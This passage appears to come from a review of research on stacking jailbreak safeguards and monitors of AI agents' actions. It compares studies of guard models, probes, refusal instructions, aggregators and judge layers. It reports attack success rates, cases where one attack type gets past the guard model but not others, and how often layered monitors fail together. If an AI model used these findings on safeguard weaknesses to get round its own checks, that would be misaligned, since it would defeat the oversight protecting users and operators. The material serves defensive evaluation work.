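| Cascade | 279 of 300 | 32 of 210 |

The judge alone caught ten more harmful requests than the cascade, with about the same number of false alarms. *CT0* concludes that the cascade's value on this task is its lower cost. To know whether a cascade also improves accuracy, a developer has to compare it with its costly member alone.

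None of these cascades issues certificates, so the false certificates of some earlier cascades cannot arise, but an attacker can still target the hand-over.

### Three measures of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak, tend to fail together. One was a guard model, a separate language model trained to detect harmful prompts and answers. The others were two probes, two filters for unusual text, an instruction encouraging the model to refuse, and an *aggregator*, which has the model answer several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority. The attacks tried to make the model comply with 100 specific harmful requests, called *behaviours*.

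They distinguish three measures:

| Measure | What the tester does | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviours reachable | Attacks each safeguard separately | Whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard |
| Same inputs missed | Sends identical prompts to every safeguard | Whether the safeguards fail on the same prompts |
| Success against the assembled stack | Attacks the complete system | What the operator faces |

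Tests should separately measure whether two safeguards fail on the same behaviours, whether they miss the same prompts, and whether an attacker can get past both at once. Two safeguards attacked separately may fail on the same ten behaviours without ever missing the same prompt. Even then, an attacker who faces both can still look for new prompts that get past both.

Some behaviours are easier to elicit than others, so even unrelated safeguards will seem to fail together. To account for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times on the unprotected model, with different random choices. Success across behaviours had an average correlation of 0.620 between pairs of runs, although there was no safeguard to cause it.

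For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest exceeded the baseline by 0.026, but the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094, so no pair failed together detectably more often than two runs of the same attack did. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of at most 0.110, because the guard model blocked so much that there were few failures to compare.

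The safeguards' failures were correlated. By one estimate, the difficulty of the behaviours accounts for 71% of the correlation among the 15 pairs. Eckhardt and Lee predicted the same effect for separately written programs.

When seven safeguards received the same 800 attack prompts, four hardly changed the outcome. Two of those four missed exactly the same prompts, but only because they blocked nothing at their chosen thresholds, so the overlap is not evidence of a shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend also sending the prompts to the unprotected model.

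This comparison was also useful on Llama-2-7b-chat, a second small model that refuses more readily, where it showed that a high block rate does not prove protection. One probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but made almost no difference, because most of those prompts would have failed anyway.

All seven safeguards together let through 2.3% of attacks on Vicuna, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, a difference too small to be meaningful. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. When tested separately, the six had all failed on the same 47% of behaviours, which would have predicted a combined rate of 47%.

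Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this gap to interactions between safeguards, but the randomness of the attack could explain much of it. A single run against the unprotected model succeeded on 74% of behaviours. With a correlation of 0.620, the joint-miss identity implies that two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. Comparing separate runs thus lowers the prediction by seven points even without safeguards. The four pairs that they attacked as assembled systems showed gaps of seven to nine points, about what this effect alone would produce.

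### A strong member under a different attack

The guard model did most of the work against the main attack, reducing its success from 74% to 3%. A second kind of attack gave a different ranking:

| Safeguard | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| The other four | 72–75% | 21–24% |

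The second attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts, which probably explains why it usually succeeded less often. Yet it got past the guard model six times as often as the first attack. Against the second attack, the guard model was hardly better than no safeguard, and the instruction to refuse, useless against the first, worked best. An operator who had tested only the first attack might have kept the guard model and dropped the instruction.

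Stacking also caused many false refusals. When the seven safeguards were tested separately on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of them. The full stack refused 83, adding 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. The harmless prompts were the same every time, so random attacks do not explain this gap. Two of the safeguards change how the model answers, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, the stack refused 398.

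These numbers may not carry over to commercial systems. The study is a preprint, and both models are small, open and several years old. It covers 100 behaviours, two kinds of attack and single prompts rather than whole conversations. An automated grader scored whether each attack had succeeded, and its result changed 4.7% of the time when it scored the same answer twice. This inconsistency is too small to explain the guard model's 3%, but it could affect the small differences between the other safeguards. On Llama-2, the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours, and the baseline correlation varied too much between runs to be useful.

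### Whether the studies conflict

Anthropic's probe strengthened its system, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's two probes blocked none of the prompts optimised against them on Vicuna. These results are compatible because the tests were very different. Anthropic's probe read every layer of its model, while each of Alotaibi and Ahmed's read only one. Anthropic measured the benefit of combining classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker knew each safeguard and searched for prompts that would pass it. Without such an attack, their stronger probe blocked 89% of harmful requests.

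The difference in false refusals has a similar cause. Anthropic's 0.05% is the rate on everyday traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, while the 83% is the rate on prompts chosen because they look harmful. The choice of prompts also made a large difference for one of the probes on Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set its threshold to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark.

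The strength of the safeguards also limits how far each study's findings apply to the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed's correlations are informative only for safeguards that fail fairly often, so they do not show whether two strong ones would complement each other. Anthropic's safeguards are strong, but its red-teamers attacked complete systems that differed in several ways. A tester would have to run the same adaptive attack against the probe alone, the classifier alone and the two combined to find out how much the pairing adds.

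### Newer results on fixed sets of attacks

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports much greater benefits from stacking. The study tested combinations of 15 defences against attacks chosen from 19 existing ones. Three input guards reduced attack success by 54.0%, 70.1% and 79.9% individually, and by 94.2% when combined so that any one of them could block a prompt. If the guards had failed independently, the combined reduction would have been about 97%, so roughly twice as many attacks got through as expected. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks and two models.

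Their most protective combination also rewrote prompts and checked answers. It reduced attack success by 97.4%, lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 9.2% and added about two seconds to each response. On two newer models, it reduced attack success by 96.3% and 100%, but rejected about 8% of harmless prompts designed to test for excessive refusals. A lighter combination of two input guards rejected only 1.2% of those prompts and reduced attack success by 84.8% and 90.4%.

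Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on unprotected models, and acknowledge that this may leave out attacks aimed at particular defences. Their results therefore apply to static attackers, who do not adapt to the defence.

Similar safeguards can check what an AI agent does instead of what it writes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested them on 1,119 proposed actions, such as commands that might delete a database. The stack had a set of 174 hand-written rules and four language models acting as judges. To express how much the layers add to each other, Yang calculates

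n = ln P/ln g,

where P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. If the layers fail independently, n equals the number of layers.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%, but only 1.25% got past both. This gives n = 2.06, about the same as two independent layers. When two judges each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, so n is only 1.3. Other combinations showed the same pattern. With escalations counted as misses, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge to between 1.9 and 2.1.

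This agrees with Anthropic's finding that a different kind of detector adds more than another of the same kind. It also shows that improving one layer may not improve the stack. Additional rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate for dangerous actions by 20%, but any three of the judges together would already have stopped every additional action these rules caught.

The rules add less protection against unfamiliar actions. They missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection from outside their usual field. If the rules and a judge fail independently, about half of the dangerous actions the judge missed there would also get past the rules. Yang found no sign that the rules and the judges failed together, but had too little data to establish that they were independent. The study, a single-author preprint, did not test the layers against an attacker who adapts to them.

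Five of Yang's conclusions depended on how actions that a layer referred to a human reviewer were counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all 47, and 9.8% if nobody reviews them.
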